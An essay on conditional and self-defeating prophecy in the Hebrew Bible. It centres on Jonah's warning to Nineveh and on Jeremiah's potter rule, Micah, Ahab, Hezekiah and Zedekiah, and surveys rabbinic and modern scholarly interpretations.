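# Conditional prophecy and warnings of doom meant to be averted: Jonah, self-defeating prophecy and AI catastrophe forecasts

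## The book of Jonah: a forecast of ruin that did not come true

A conditional prophecy announces what God will do if the people addressed do not change. The speaker may leave that condition unstated. If the people then change and the announced event does not happen, those who heard the prophecy have to decide whether it was false. The Hebrew Bible contains many such prophecies. In the best known, the prophet Jonah warns that Nineveh will be overthrown in forty days, but the Ninevites reform and the city survives. Jewish and Christian interpreters have argued over that outcome since antiquity. Social scientists and philosophers have met the same difficulty in a secular form, since a prediction of disaster can fail because people believed it.

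The book of Jonah has forty-eight verses in four chapters and belongs to the Twelve, the short prophetic books that Christians call the Minor Prophets. The other books consist largely of speeches. Posen Library's *Jonah* notes in its introduction that this one is a story about a prophet who says very little.

A Hebrew prophet spoke to others on God's behalf. The biblical narrators usually begin with a formula ("the word of the Lord came to" so-and-so), and the prophet then carries the message to a king, a people or a city. Prediction was part of the work, but the Posen editors think the book of Jonah teaches that a prophet's real task is to bring about repentance. In an oracle of judgment, a prophet announces a coming punishment in God's name. Repentance means turning from a course of conduct, in deeds as well as in feeling; the Hebrew verb, *shuv*, means "to turn". God relents, in Hebrew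 *niham*, when he does not carry out a punishment he has announced.

### The flight and the fish

God orders Jonah son of Amittai to go to Nineveh, a great city of the Assyrian empire in what is now northern Iraq, and proclaim judgment on it. Jonah instead goes to the port of Joppa and boards a ship for distant Tarshish. God sends a storm. The pagan sailors pray to their own gods, throw the cargo overboard and cast lots to find out whose fault the storm is. The lot falls on Jonah, who tells them to throw him into the sea. They first try to row ashore, but when that fails they throw him in, and the sea goes calm. A huge fish swallows Jonah and keeps him inside it for three days and nights. He prays, and the fish spits him out on dry land.

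The narrator has still not explained why Jonah ran away, but the storm scene includes a line that the king of Nineveh will later nearly repeat. The ship's captain finds Jonah asleep below deck and tells him to pray: "Perhaps the god will be kind to us and we will not perish." The rabbi and Bible teacher Hayyim Angel, in *The Meaning of the Book of Jonah*, observes that the captain repeats two of the words God used when first sending Jonah out ("up" and "call"), so the pagan captain talks like a prophet while Jonah behaves like the people prophets complain about.

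### Five words in Hebrew

In chapter 3 God sends Jonah a second time, to proclaim "what I tell you", and this time he goes. The narrator describes a city three days' walk across. The real Nineveh was much smaller. The Steinsaltz Center puts its walls at 12 kilometres around and its area at roughly 7.5 square kilometres, which a walker could cross in an hour or so. Jonah walks one day into the city and calls out, "Forty days more, and Nineveh shall be overthrown!" This is all he preaches, and in Hebrew it is five words, *od arba'im yom ve-Nineveh nehpakhet*.

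Jonah gives no reason for the ruin, names no god, asks for nothing and sets no condition. Angel reports that Malbim, a nineteenth-century commentator, blamed Jonah for this. Malbim thought the prophet was still rebelling as he walked through the city, because he should have offered repentance as a way out but instead proclaimed unconditional doom. Readers cannot check this charge, because the narrator quotes only Jonah's version of the message God told him to deliver.

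The last word, *nehpakhet*, is the hardest to interpret. It comes from a root meaning to turn something over. A translators' note on Logos Bible Software's *Jonah 3:4* lists the root's uses for cities that fall to an army or to God, including Sodom and Gomorrah, and adds that the participle here points to something imminent. The medieval commentator Radak, quoted in Hebrew Bible Study's *Commentary for Jonah 3:4*, says Nineveh would be overturned like Sodom and Gomorrah because its people acted like theirs. But the root can also describe a change of character. The prophet Samuel uses the same form of the same verb when he tells Saul that he will turn into another man (1 Samuel 10:6).

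The rabbis of the *Babylonian Talmud*, a compilation of Jewish law and debate from late antiquity, used this double sense to resolve a legal difficulty. In the tractate Sanhedrin, folio 89b, they discuss the prophet who suppresses his message, for which Jonah is their standard example. One teacher says that such a man is flogged. Another objects that nobody could have given him the warning the law requires, since nobody else knew he had a message. Abaye answers that the man's fellow prophets knew, because God reveals his plans to the prophets (Amos 3:7). The rabbis then consider whether the heavenly court might have reversed the decree, so that the prophet was right to keep quiet. One reply is that the court would then have informed all the prophets, but this meets the objection that it did not inform Jonah when it spared Nineveh. The final answer is that there was nothing to inform him of,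 because God had told him only that Nineveh would be "turned", and he did not know whether for good or for evil. Weinbach (2010), in *Sanhedrin 86*, a short digest of these pages, concludes that Jonah had misunderstood his own prophecy.

As an account of what the writer of Jonah meant, the Talmud's answer conflicts with 3:10, where God takes back a punishment. If he had only ever promised a turning, he would have had no punishment to take back. A gloss that editors print in brackets within the commentary of Rashi, the eleventh-century French scholar, avoids this problem by letting the verb cover both outcomes. If the Ninevites do not repent, the city will be overturned; if they do, the people will be, from bad to good. The biblical scholar Ben Zvi, in *Jonah 4:11 and the Metaprophetic Character of the Book of Jonah*, argues that Jonah, the Ninevites and anyone following the plot hear a threat,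 while a reader who knows what comes next can also hear that Nineveh is about to reform itself. He takes the pun as a comment on prophecy in general, since it lets God's word come true by changing the people who hear it.

The sentence can also work as a warning without any pun. Chanreiso Lungleng, an Old Testament lecturer in Dehradun, India, published a monograph on Jonah in 2025, and a page of it appears in Scriptural Mormonism's *Chanreiso Lungleng on the Contingent Nature of Jonah's Prophecy Concerning Nineveh* (2025). Lungleng finds little evidence that Jonah was declaring a fixed fate. He borrows an earlier scholar's argument that Jonah could have made a mere prediction from the safety of Israel, and had to go to Nineveh because the people there were meant to act on the message. He also cites the rule in Jeremiah 18 that God will relent if a threatened nation turns from evil. The argument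 from the journey is a good one, and the forty days strengthen it, since it would be odd to travel to Nineveh to announce a deadline if the people could do nothing before it. Still, the message the Ninevites heard stated no condition.

Jonah gives the city forty days in the Hebrew text but three in the Septuagint, the ancient Greek translation of the Hebrew scriptures. intertextual.bible's *Texts in Conversation* compares the two versions and includes a comment by John Beck, who thinks the shorter deadline heightens the tension and makes the Ninevites' immediate reaction easier to understand. Ben Zvi suggests a more practical motive, that three days is a more natural time than forty for Jonah to sit outside the city in chapter 4, waiting to see what will happen. Both scholars treat forty as the original and three as the change. The shorter deadline also makes the threat harder to answer,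 since it leaves little time for anything beyond a fast, such as issuing a decree and mending one's ways.

### What the Ninevites did

The people of Nineveh took Jonah's warning seriously. They "believed God", proclaimed a fast and put on sackcloth, the rough cloth of mourning. The king left his throne, sat in ashes and decreed that no person or animal could eat or drink, that people and animals must wear sackcloth, and that everyone must turn from evil and injustice. Weinbach remarks that a man who brought such a message to a modern capital would probably end up in a mental institution, and attributes the Ninevites' response to the noble motives of the city's founder. A simpler explanation is that the story contrasts Nineveh with Israel. Elsewhere in the Bible, as Posen Library's editors note, Israelites and Judahites hear such warnings and do not heed them.

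The king of Nineveh ends his decree with a question: "Who knows but that God may turn and relent?" The notes at translation.bible's *Honorary "rare" construct denoting God ("pacify")* explain "Who knows?" as a Hebrew idiom for "perhaps", which also occurs in Joel 2:14, 2 Samuel 12:22 and Esther 4:14. The idiom gives no assurance. In 2 Samuel, King David uses it to explain why he fasted for his sick child, who died anyway. The king of Nineveh therefore supplies the condition that Jonah left out, but only as a hope. He has no rule or offer from God to rely on, and he reasons that reform might work and that nothing else is available.

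The king hopes that God will *niham*, a verb that in this verse could mean either "change his mind, relent" or "have compassion". A translators' handbook by SIL, an organisation that supports Bible translation, recommends the first sense, partly because a pagan king knew little about Jonah's compassionate God and mainly wanted God to change his decision.

The next verse is central to later discussions. "God saw what they did", how they were turning back from their evil ways, and he renounced the punishment he had planned and did not carry it out (3:10). Repeated words link the people's change to God's more closely in Hebrew than in English. The same verb, *shuv*, describes the people turning from their evil and the king's hope that God would turn as well. The word for the Ninevites' evil, *ra'ah*, is also the word for the harm God had intended.

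Jewish tradition focused on the word "did". In the Mishnah, the law code at the core of the Talmud, an elder addresses the congregation on a public fast day. In the version in Sefaria's *Ein Yaakov (Glick Edition), Taanit.2*, he reminds them that God looked at the Ninevites' deeds, not at their sackcloth and fasting. The rabbis also imagined what those deeds involved. According to the teacher Samuel, in a passage that Sefaria's *Yonah # 4* reproduces, a man who had stolen a beam and built it into a palace would tear down the whole palace to return it. But in the Jerusalem Talmud, the smaller compilation from the land of Israel, Simeon ben Laqish says that the Ninevites "repented in trickery". In the excerpt at Hebrew Bible Study's *Talmud for Jonah 3:8*, he says they shut calves away from their mothers so that the animals would cry out to each other. The biblical narrator does not support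 this suspicion, but it shows that even in antiquity some readers thought the city had been let off too lightly.

### Why Jonah was angry

The outcome greatly displeases Jonah. The Hebrew word *ra'ah* appears again here, since to Jonah, God's sparing of the city was a great evil. He prays, explaining that he fled because he knew from the start that God was "compassionate and gracious", slow to anger and given to renouncing punishment. He asks to die, then leaves the city, builds a shelter to the east of it and waits to see what will happen. God makes a plant grow over him for shade, which makes Jonah very happy. At dawn the next day God sends a worm that kills the plant, and then a hot wind, and Jonah asks to die again. When God asks whether he is really so upset about the plant, Jonah says yes. God answers that Jonah cared about a plant he had not worked for or grown, which appeared and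 perished overnight. God then asks whether he himself should not care about Nineveh, which has more than 120,000 people "who do not yet know their right hand from their left", and many animals. The book ends without a reply from Jonah.

So Jonah names what angers him, God's readiness to relent, but does not say what is wrong with it. Interpreters have had to supply the objection.

One old answer is that Jonah feared for his reputation. Tiemeyer (2017), in *Peace for Our Time*, surveys the traditional explanations and quotes this one from Pirqe de-Rabbi Eliezer, an early medieval retelling of biblical stories. In that version, God had earlier sent Jonah to announce the destruction of Jerusalem. The people repented, God spared them, and the Israelites called Jonah a false prophet. When God orders him to Nineveh, Jonah reasons that these gentiles are also close to repenting, and asks himself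 whether the other nations must now call him a false prophet too. His warnings discredit him because they work, a predicament close to what the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy calls the Jonah paradox.

Isaac Abarbanel, the fifteenth-century Portuguese statesman and commentator, rejected this explanation. According to Angel, he argued that the Ninevites' repentance showed they took Jonah for a true prophet, and that Jonah never shows any concern about his reputation. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because people who believe a prophet before the deadline can still laugh at him after it. The second is hard to answer, because Jonah could have used his prayer to complain that God had made a liar of him, but he talks about mercy instead. Lungleng concludes from the same verse that the legitimacy of prophecy is unlikely to be the book's main concern. God's reply also supports Abarbanel's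 view, because the plant is a lesson about pity, which would not address a grievance about a failed prediction.

One detail still gives the old answer some support. Jonah's list of God's qualities comes from Exodus 34:6, where God describes himself to Moses, but Angel notes that Jonah's version ends differently. Where Exodus has "faithfulness", *emet*, Jonah has "renouncing punishment". *Emet* also means truth, and it is the root of Amittai, the name of Jonah's father. A reader could take the change as a hint that God abandoned truth by relenting. But Joel 2:13 gives the list with the same ending and without complaint, so the wording may simply have been common at the time.

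Many recent scholars think instead that Jonah begrudged mercy to foreigners or enemies. In Angel's version, his objection is religious, and he cannot bear that God forgives people who have given up injustice but remain pagans. Jonah introduces himself to the sailors with "I am a Hebrew", and in the fish he contrasts himself with those who "cling to empty folly" (idol-worshippers, on Rashi's reading). This interpretation accounts for the large part the sailors play, and God's last question suits a man who thinks that Nineveh does not deserve care. But Jonah also tells the pagan crew to throw him overboard so that the sea will calm down for them, which is strange if he despises them, unless he merely wanted to die.

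Abarbanel thought Jonah refused to go because he knew Assyria would attack Israel and wanted Nineveh to stay wicked so that God would destroy it. On this reading Jonah was prepared to drown for his people, and Abarbanel compares him with Moses, who offered his own life for Israel after the sin of the golden calf. Angel objects that the Nineveh of the story is hardly the historical Assyrian capital. It resembles Sodom, its king has no name, and nobody mentions Israel. The ending is also hard to reconcile with Abarbanel's reading, because if Jonah feared for Israel, telling him that Nineveh is full of innocents and cattle would not address his fear.

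The twentieth-century scholars Yehoshua Bachrach, Elyakim Ben-Menahem and Uriel Simon read Jonah's complaint as a protest against repentance itself. They cite a passage of the Jerusalem Talmud in which wisdom, prophecy and God are each asked what should happen to a sinner. Wisdom answers that misfortune will pursue him and prophecy that he will die, while God says, "let him repent and gain atonement". On this reading, Jonah would side with prophecy against God. This fits 4:2 better than any theory about Assyria, but Angel replies that most prophets seem to have accepted repentance without running away, and that the sailors, who take up a quarter of the book, have nothing to repent of.

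Lungleng's monograph *Jonah's Motive in the Light of Exodus 32–34* defends the prophet. According to the publisher's outline, on Sheffield Phoenix Press' *Chanreiso Lungleng* page, scholars have called him a "bigoted nationalist", a "jingoist" and a "hypocrite", but Lungleng argues that Jonah's motive was zeal for God's glory. In Exodus 32–34, Israel makes the golden calf, God resolves to destroy the people but relents when Moses pleads, and God then proclaims the qualities that Jonah recites. Lungleng reads Jonah as protecting God's reputation, and God as teaching him that divine glory shows most brightly in compassion, even toward a gentile city. Lungleng also takes seriously that God credits Jonah with pity in 4:10.

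Jonah is clearly quoting Exodus, which raises his quarrel with God above personal spite. But the quotation also creates a problem for the theory that he is defending God's reputation. Moses appeals to that reputation to obtain mercy, asking what the Egyptians would say if God killed the people he had rescued (Exodus 32:12), whereas Jonah would be defending it by opposing mercy. Jonah also never mentions God's glory. His pity for the plant is doubtful evidence of good character, because the narrator says he was happy about the shade and miserable in the sun, and God's "you cared about the plant" could easily be ironic. On the evidence of chapter 4 alone, the reading that needs the fewest assumptions is that Jonah thought Nineveh ought to be punished and could not accept a God who would let it off. The author leaves open whether he thought so out of national feeling, religious contempt or a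 strict idea of justice.

Yates (2016), in *The "Weeping Prophet" and "Pouting Prophet" in Dialogue*, compares Jonah with Jeremiah, who is famous for grieving over the people he condemned. Yates finds that the echoes of Jeremiah help make Jonah a parody, an "anti-prophet", and that both books present repentance as the proper response to a prophet's word. Jonah objects when his audience responds this way.

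### The reason God gives, and the question with no question mark

In chapter 3 the Ninevites seem to have saved themselves by reforming, but God does not mention their reform in his closing speech (4:11). He speaks of how many they are, how little they understand, and their animals. Angel explains that God forgave the Ninevites' immorality once they repented, and that their not knowing right from left refers to their false gods, which he was willing to tolerate. *Why Does God Really Spare Nineveh* proposes that a later author rewrote an older comic tale about dim-witted Ninevites, which had no repentance in it, as a serious work on justice and prophecy. The older tale is a reconstruction, and no copy of it exists. Even without this proposal, the two reasons for sparing the city are hard to reconcile. If the reform saved Nineveh, Jonah's warning succeeded, but if God would have pitied the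 city in any case, the warning may have made no difference.

Most scholars read the book's closing sentence, 4:11, as a question, but it may be a statement. Hebrew usually marks a question with a particle or a question word, and 4:11 has neither. Ben Zvi accepts that the words can grammatically mean "as for me, I will not have pity on Nineveh". Alan Cooper and Philippe Guillaume prefer that translation, Cooper because the book of Nahum foretells the city's destruction. But Ben Zvi shows that unmarked questions are common enough in biblical Hebrew (Isaac's "you are my son Esau?" in Genesis 27:24 is one). He also shows that the speech compares Jonah's concern for a plant he had not worked for with the concern God might have for a great city. This is an argument from the lesser case to the greater, and it fails if God ends by saying that he will not care.

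He still does not reject the statement. The book's original audience knew that Nineveh lay in ruins, so for them the story had two endings, one in which God spares the city and one in which he destroys it as announced.

### Date, genre and the real Nineveh

The book of Jonah takes as its main character a prophet, Jonah son of Amittai, who is mentioned once elsewhere in the Hebrew Bible. That verse, 2 Kings 14:25, places him under Jeroboam II, who ruled the northern kingdom of Israel from about 786 to 746 BC. According to Tiemeyer, most scholars date the book after 612 BC. Ben Zvi places its first readers in the late Persian period, which would mean it was written perhaps three centuries after Jonah lived. Some evangelical scholars defend an earlier date and a historical core.

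The Posen editors call the book evidently fictional, citing the fish, the lack of a historical setting, and Ninevites who are never called Assyrians and do not resemble them. Scholars have classed it as satire, parody or a short story, and Tiemeyer speaks of "historical fiction". Even the setting may come from legend. *Eternal Delight and Deliciousness* compares the book's Nineveh with the one in Greek texts, a magnificent city long since destroyed, and infers that the pardon cannot be as simple as it looks. *Jonah* is no less useful as a source of ideas about prophecy, but it provides no historical example of a warning that saved a city.

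The Assyrians conquered the northern kingdom under Sargon II in 721 BC and devastated Judah under Sennacherib in 701 BC, as Jonah had feared in Abarbanel's reading. The historical Nineveh fell in 612 BC to an alliance of Babylonians and Medes. The prophet Nahum, whose book stands near Jonah's in the Twelve, had announced its destruction. Anyone who read Jonah after these events knew that the city God spared had gone on to ruin Israel and had then been destroyed itself.

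Tiemeyer lists three of the ways interpreters have reconciled Jonah with Nahum: the repentance may not have lasted, Jonah may express God's final will and Nahum a temporary one, or the prophet may have been wrong not to trust that justice would come in the end. Nothing in the text of Jonah supports a lapse, though a lapse would fit a conditional threat, which would return when the old conduct did. Tiemeyer proposes that the book's author expected readers to notice the mismatch. She compares the book to a television drama about Anne Boleyn that ended with her wedding to Henry VIII, where the happy ending makes viewers uneasy because they know about the execution. On that view, Jonah's oracle is a prophecy written after the event with a deliberately false date, and the author uses the sparing of the city to make readers ask what harm that mercy led to. The author never alludes to the later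 events, which weakens this reading, but Tiemeyer is surely right that nobody in Persian-period Judah could have forgotten them.

### Three later uses of the story

Jews read the whole book aloud in the afternoon service of Yom Kippur, the Day of Atonement, when the congregation has been fasting since the previous evening. Sasson (2023), in *Jonah Struggles with God's Compassion*, notes that the reading continues with Micah 7:18–20, which praises God's forgiveness, as if Jonah had finally accepted it.

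In the Gospel of Matthew (12:41), Jesus tells his critics that the men of Nineveh will rise at the last judgment and condemn the critics' generation, because the Ninevites repented at Jonah's preaching and something greater than Jonah is now present. He emphasizes that these foreigners listened and does not mention that Jonah's prediction failed.

The Qur'an (10:98) describes the people of Jonah (Yunus in Arabic) as the only community whose belief came in time to save it. God lifted the punishment of disgrace from them and let them enjoy life for a while. Botros (2023), in a dissertation on how the early Christian and Muslim communities read the story, describes the Yunus of Islamic literature as a man of prayer, impatient but repentant. In this version both the prophet and the city repent, and the words "for a while" are consistent with Nineveh's fall in 612 BC.

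## Conditional prophecy in the Hebrew Bible

Nobody in the book of Jonah tells the Ninevites that a change of conduct will save them. The rule that a nation can avert its doom by changing its conduct appears in the book of Jeremiah. Jeremiah prophesied in Jerusalem in the decades before the Babylonians destroyed the city in 586 BC.

### The potter's rule

God sends Jeremiah to a potter's workshop, where he sees the potter rework the clay of a spoiled pot into a different one. God asks whether he cannot do the same with Israel, then states a rule that applies to any nation or kingdom (Jeremiah 18:7–10). If he has decreed that a nation will fall and it turns from its evil, he will relent of the harm he planned. If he has decreed that a nation will prosper and it does evil and ignores him, he will relent of the good. The Hebrew verb for "relent" is *niham* in both cases.

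The potter image fits the rule only loosely. Clay makes no choices, and a potter can remake a pot on a whim, whereas God's decision depends on what the nation does. Chisholm (2007), in *Making Sense of Prophecy*, resolves this mismatch by treating the clay as uncooperative, so that the potter has to improvise. Talbert (2026), in *A Royal Fellowship of Death*, emphasizes the potter's right to remake what he has begun. The spoiled pot best matches the half of the rule about promises, since the potter intended a good vessel and the clay failed to become one.

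The Hebrew links the image of the potter to the rule more closely than English can. The verb *shuv*, "to turn", first describes the potter, in an idiom for doing a thing again, and then the nation that turns from its evil. God uses it again when he appeals to the people of Judah to turn back (18:11). In the same verse he says that he is "devising" disaster for them, and according to a note in Sefaria's translation, the Hebrew word for "devising" is also the word for "potter". Judah can still be reshaped, and the disaster is still only a plan. But God expects the people to answer "It is no use" and follow their own plans (18:12). Talbert remarks that this is the first direct application of the rule, and that Judah wastes the chance.

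God's promise that the family of Eli, a priest in the generation before Israel had kings, would hold the priesthood forever is a clear case of a promise that lapsed. After Eli let his corrupt sons keep their posts, a prophet brought him a message in which God recalls the promise, with no condition attached, and then withdraws it (1 Samuel 2:30).

### The same words in Jonah

Talbert sets Jeremiah's rule beside the account of Nineveh's escape and finds the same six Hebrew words in both.

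| Hebrew word | Jeremiah 18:7–8 | Jonah 3:8–10 |
|---|---|---|
| *dibber*, speak | God speaks against a nation | God does not do the harm he had spoken of |
| *avad*, perish (or, in another form, destroy) | God threatens to destroy it | The king hopes that his people will not perish |
| *shuv*, turn | The nation turns from its evil | The people turn from theirs, and the king hopes that God will turn |
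| *ra'ah*, evil or harm | The nation's evil, and the harm God planned | The people's evil, and the harm God announced |
| *niham*, relent | God relents | The king hopes that God will relent, and he does |
| *asah*, do | The harm God planned to do | The harm God said he would do and did not do |

Talbert concludes that Nineveh is the model example of Jeremiah's rule. The plot does fit the rule, but the parallels do not prove that the writer of Jonah was working from Jeremiah. Jonah 3:10 most closely matches Exodus 32:14, where God relents of the harm he had "spoken" of doing to his people. In Jeremiah he relents of harm he had "planned". Since Jonah quotes Exodus a few verses later, its writer may have taken the phrase from there, or all three writers may have used a common formula. Either way, an Israelite reader would have recognised the pattern, while the king of Nineveh had to guess whether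 God would relent.

### Micah's threat, and its return

A prophecy that had not come true once helped save Jeremiah's life. Around 609 BC, at the start of King Jehoiakim's reign, God told him to stand in the temple court and warn the worshippers that the temple would become like Shiloh, an earlier sanctuary that lay in ruins, unless they obeyed. The priests and the temple prophets seized him and called for his death. In the trial scene in USCCB's *Jeremiah, Chapter 26*, from the US Catholic bishops' annotated Bible, some of the elders then cited a precedent. A century earlier, the prophet Micah had announced that "Zion shall be plowed as a field" (Micah 3:12). King Hezekiah did not put Micah to death, but feared God and begged for his favour, and God relented.

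Micah stated no condition. His threat follows an indictment of Judah's rulers, prophets and priests and begins with "therefore". Only the elders say that Hezekiah's response saved the city. The books of Kings describe Hezekiah's religious reforms and his prayer when the Assyrians threatened Jerusalem, but they never mention Micah. Bible Gateway's *ESV Reformation Study Bible* dates the Assyrian threat to 701 BC and connects it with Micah's warning. The elders spoke a century later, in defence of Jeremiah, so their speech is weak evidence of what turned the Assyrians back. It is much better evidence of how the writer expected Judeans to judge prophets, because the argument works only if everyone present already accepts that Micah was a true prophet and that his prediction had failed. The precedent did not protect Uriah, who in the same chapter preaches the same message as Jeremiah, flees to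 Egypt, and is killed with a sword after Jehoiakim's men bring him back.

Chisholm and Talbert both count Hezekiah's response as repentance, which is a reasonable inference, though the elders mention only his fear of God and his plea. The Hebrew phrase for the plea also describes Moses begging God to spare Israel in Exodus. In practice, then, repentance and prayer often came together, and an ancient reader may not have distinguished them.

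In 586 BC the Babylonians did destroy Jerusalem. Chisholm thinks this "essentially fulfilled" Micah's threat, because the people had returned to the sin he denounced and so brought back God's response. The biblical scholar G. B. Caird called Micah's prophecy cancelled rather than unfulfilled, which Chisholm amends to "provisionally cancelled". This would also explain why Micah's book still contained the threat after it had been averted. Judeans who read it would remember what they had escaped, and might keep up the conduct that had saved them.

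No biblical writer says that Micah's oracle came back into force, however. By 586 Jeremiah had issued many threats himself, and these are enough to explain the city's fall. Similarly, Nahum made a new announcement of Nineveh's destruction. Jeremiah 34 comes closer to describing a threat that returns. During the Babylonian siege the people of Jerusalem released their Hebrew slaves, as the law required, and then took them back. God says that they had turned and done right, and then turned again. The Babylonian army had meanwhile withdrawn, and he promises to bring it back to burn the city. But the writer does not say that the army had left because the slaves were released.

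### Ahab's postponement

Ahab, who ruled the northern kingdom of Israel in the ninth century BC, wanted a vineyard beside his palace, but its owner, Naboth, refused to give it up. Queen Jezebel arranged a false charge against Naboth, and the men of his town stoned him. The prophet Elijah met Ahab in the vineyard and announced that dogs would lick up the king's blood and that God would wipe out his descendants. Ahab tore his clothes, put on sackcloth and fasted. God then told Elijah that, because Ahab had humbled himself, the disaster would fall on his house in his son's days instead of his own (1 Kings 21:29). Ahab died in battle not long afterwards. Two of his sons reigned after him before an army officer named Jehu killed the rest of the family.

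God postponed the sentence on Ahab's family but did not withdraw it or forgive Ahab. Talbert thinks Ahab believed the message and grieved over it but did not repent, and he offers God's delay in response as an example of mercy by degrees. A comparison with Nineveh supports him. The Ninevites also fasted in sackcloth, but they gave up their violence too, whereas the narrator of Kings never says that Ahab returned the vineyard. Still, this is Talbert's interpretation, and the only reason God gives is that Ahab humbled himself. The delay also means that the punishment for Naboth's murder falls on people who had no part in it, an awkward result that the narrator passes over.

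### Prayer: Hezekiah, Moses and Amos

When Hezekiah, the king in the elders' story, fell ill, Isaiah told him to put his affairs in order because he was about to die, adding "you shall not recover". In USCCB's translation of *2 Kings, Chapter 20*, Hezekiah turned to the wall, reminded God how faithfully he had lived, and wept. Isaiah had not yet left the central courtyard when God sent him back to tell Hezekiah that he would recover, go up to the temple on the third day, and live another fifteen years.

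Jeremiah's rule does not cover Hezekiah's case, because Hezekiah is one man, not a nation, and he appeals to his good record rather than turning from any evil. Isaiah's first message also sounds more final than Jonah's, since it rules out any other outcome. Hezekiah's prayer changes the outcome within minutes.

Moses prays for other people, the Israelites who made the golden calf. God tells him, "leave me alone", so that he can destroy them and make a new nation from Moses. Moses appeals to God's reputation in Egypt and reminds him that he swore to Abraham, Isaac and Jacob that their descendants would have the land. God relents (Exodus 32:14). The people have done nothing to earn this. They have not heard the threat, and when Moses comes down from Mount Sinai they are still dancing around the calf. But the Levites kill about three thousand of them on Moses' orders, and God says he will one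 day punish the people for their sin.

In Exodus 32 God announces the punishment only to Moses, so the announcement cannot reform the people. Any theory of why God announces punishments in advance has to account for this. Many interpreters have thought that God told Moses so that he could respond. Tiemeyer (2006), in *God's Hidden Compassion*, lists Jewish and Christian commentators, from the rabbis and Jerome to modern scholars, who understood "leave me alone" as an invitation to intercede. On their reading, Moses was not holding on to God, so the words implied that he could. Talbert adds that, according to Psalm 106:23, God would have destroyed the people had Moses not stood in the breach. He takes this as a reply to anyone who thinks that God was only bluffing.

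Later, when the Israelites refuse to enter the promised land, God makes the same threat and Moses pleads again, with partial success (Numbers 14). The nation survives, but the generation that refused dies in the wilderness. Talbert infers that God may respond to intercession but is not obliged to. He also points out that God nowhere states a rule about intercession. Jeremiah 18 gives one for repentance, but the power of intercession has to be inferred from stories like these.

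Amos, a prophet of the eighth century BC, intercedes for Israel, successfully at first and then without success. God shows him a swarm of locusts stripping the land, Amos begs him to forgive, and God relents. God then shows him a fire consuming the land, Amos begs him to stop, and God relents again. Amos's only argument is "How can Jacob stand? He is so small!" He makes no excuse for Israel and does not suggest that it might reform. Tiemeyer notices that he asks for forgiveness in the first vision but only for a halt in the second. God cancels the locusts and then the fire, but he never pardons Israel.

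The next two visions instead show objects that stand for Israel's fall: a metal wall or plumb line (the Hebrew is obscure) and a basket of summer fruit. God asks Amos what he sees and, as soon as Amos answers, declares that he will spare Israel no longer. This time Amos does not plead. Tiemeyer thinks God deliberately gives him no chance to plead, because God has already given in twice and wants to protect his decision from his own compassion.

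Tiemeyer reads three passages in Jeremiah in the same way. In 7:16, 11:14 and 14:11 God forbids the prophet to pray for Judah. She argues that God would have no reason to forbid the prayers if they could do nothing. Talbert rejects this inference and cites Jeremiah 15:1, where God says that not even Moses and Samuel could win him over. In his view God is refusing in advance, and praying against a settled decision would be disobedience. Tiemeyer grants that the third passage, which includes 15:1, sounds more final than the other two. Her reading works best for Amos, where God has just relented twice. For Jeremiah it depends on assuming that nobody forbids useless requests, but people sometimes do so because they are tired of hearing them.

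### Zedekiah's choice

While the Babylonians were besieging Jerusalem, Zedekiah, the last king of Judah, sent for Jeremiah in secret. Jeremiah told him that if he surrendered to the Babylonian commanders, he and his family would live and the city would not burn, but if he refused, the Babylonians would burn it and he would not escape (Jeremiah 38:17–18). Zedekiah replied that he was afraid the Judeans who had already gone over to the enemy might abuse him. Jeremiah assured him that this would not happen and begged him to obey, but Zedekiah did not surrender. In the next chapter the Babylonians take the city, kill his sons in front of him, put out his eyes and burn Jerusalem.

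Unlike the Ninevites, Zedekiah had a stated condition, a promise attached to it, a prophet who wanted him to accept, and time to ask questions. The prediction still came true, because he chose not to meet the condition. Talbert concludes that the deaths and the burning "need not have happened". The condition also differs in kind from the one in chapter 18. God asks the king to surrender, a political act that most of his officers would have called treason, and says nothing here about idols or injustice.

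Chisholm uses this scene to interpret an earlier one. In Jeremiah 34:2–5 the prophet tells Zedekiah that Babylon will capture him and burn the city, and immediately afterwards that he will die in peace and receive a royal mourning. Chisholm reads these as two alternatives with an unstated "if" that chapter 38 later spells out. That is possible, but it has to be shown that the passage needs an "if", and the two statements do not have to conflict. Zedekiah could be captured and still escape execution, and according to Jeremiah 52:11 he did die in a Babylonian prison.

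### What a prophet does by announcing a judgment

Many announcements in these stories do not come true, so several scholars have asked whether the announcements were mainly meant to inform people about the future. Chisholm, who teaches Old Testament at Dallas Theological Seminary, distinguishes two uses of prediction. A *performative* utterance carries out an act, as when a judge acquits a defendant. Chisholm calls a prediction performative when God announces his intention unconditionally, so that the announcement sets in motion the events that fulfil it. A *dynamic* utterance is meant to change its hearers by moving them, teaching them or altering their commitments. He thinks prophetic predictions are "often (usually?)" dynamic. A prophet who announces a punishment in this way is trying to prevent it, and one who announces a blessing is encouraging people to do what will bring it about.

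*When Prophecy Appears To Fail, Check Your Hermeneutic* (Chisholm, 2010) compares prophetic announcements to the talk of a husband or wife pouring out the troubles of a hard day, whose main purpose is not to pass on information. Chisholm's best evidence is the Hebrew word *ulay*, "perhaps". When God sends Jeremiah to the temple court, he says that perhaps the people will listen (26:3). He says much the same when he has Jeremiah write his prophecies down (36:3) and when he orders Ezekiel to act out the exile (12:3). Because God says this to the prophet while giving him his orders, it shows that the announcement is meant to get the people to listen. Chisholm also distinguishes two levels of what God wants. The prophets' appeals express his first wish, that people should obey and live, and their predictions express what he will do if they refuse.

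This account is weaker where a prophet makes no appeal. Jonah's five words contain none, and neither does Isaiah's message to Hezekiah, apart from the advice to put his affairs in order. In such cases Chisholm has to infer the purpose of the message from how the story ends. He also treats "performative" as if it meant "irrevocable", but a judge performs an act by passing sentence, and a higher court can undo it.

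Houston (1993), in *What Did the Prophets Think They Were Doing?*, takes up that possibility. He draws on speech-act theory, and its philosophers' distinction between what a speaker does in saying something (its *illocutionary* force) and the effects on the hearers (its *perlocutionary* effects). In the passages that Chisholm quotes, Houston argues that an oracle of judgment is declarative, meaning that by speaking it the prophet puts its hearers, or some third party, into "an objective state of condemnation". In his view, the words take effect as a verdict does, through the conventions and institutions behind them, not by magic. The condemnation is real from that moment, but God can still lift it.

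Scholars had long disputed whether the prophets meant to condemn Israel outright or to wake it up. Houston thinks the question no longer needs an answer. People under sentence mourn because they are condemned, and they plead for mercy because the sentence can still be appealed. Both reactions follow from the same announcement, and neither shows that the prophet intended only one of them.

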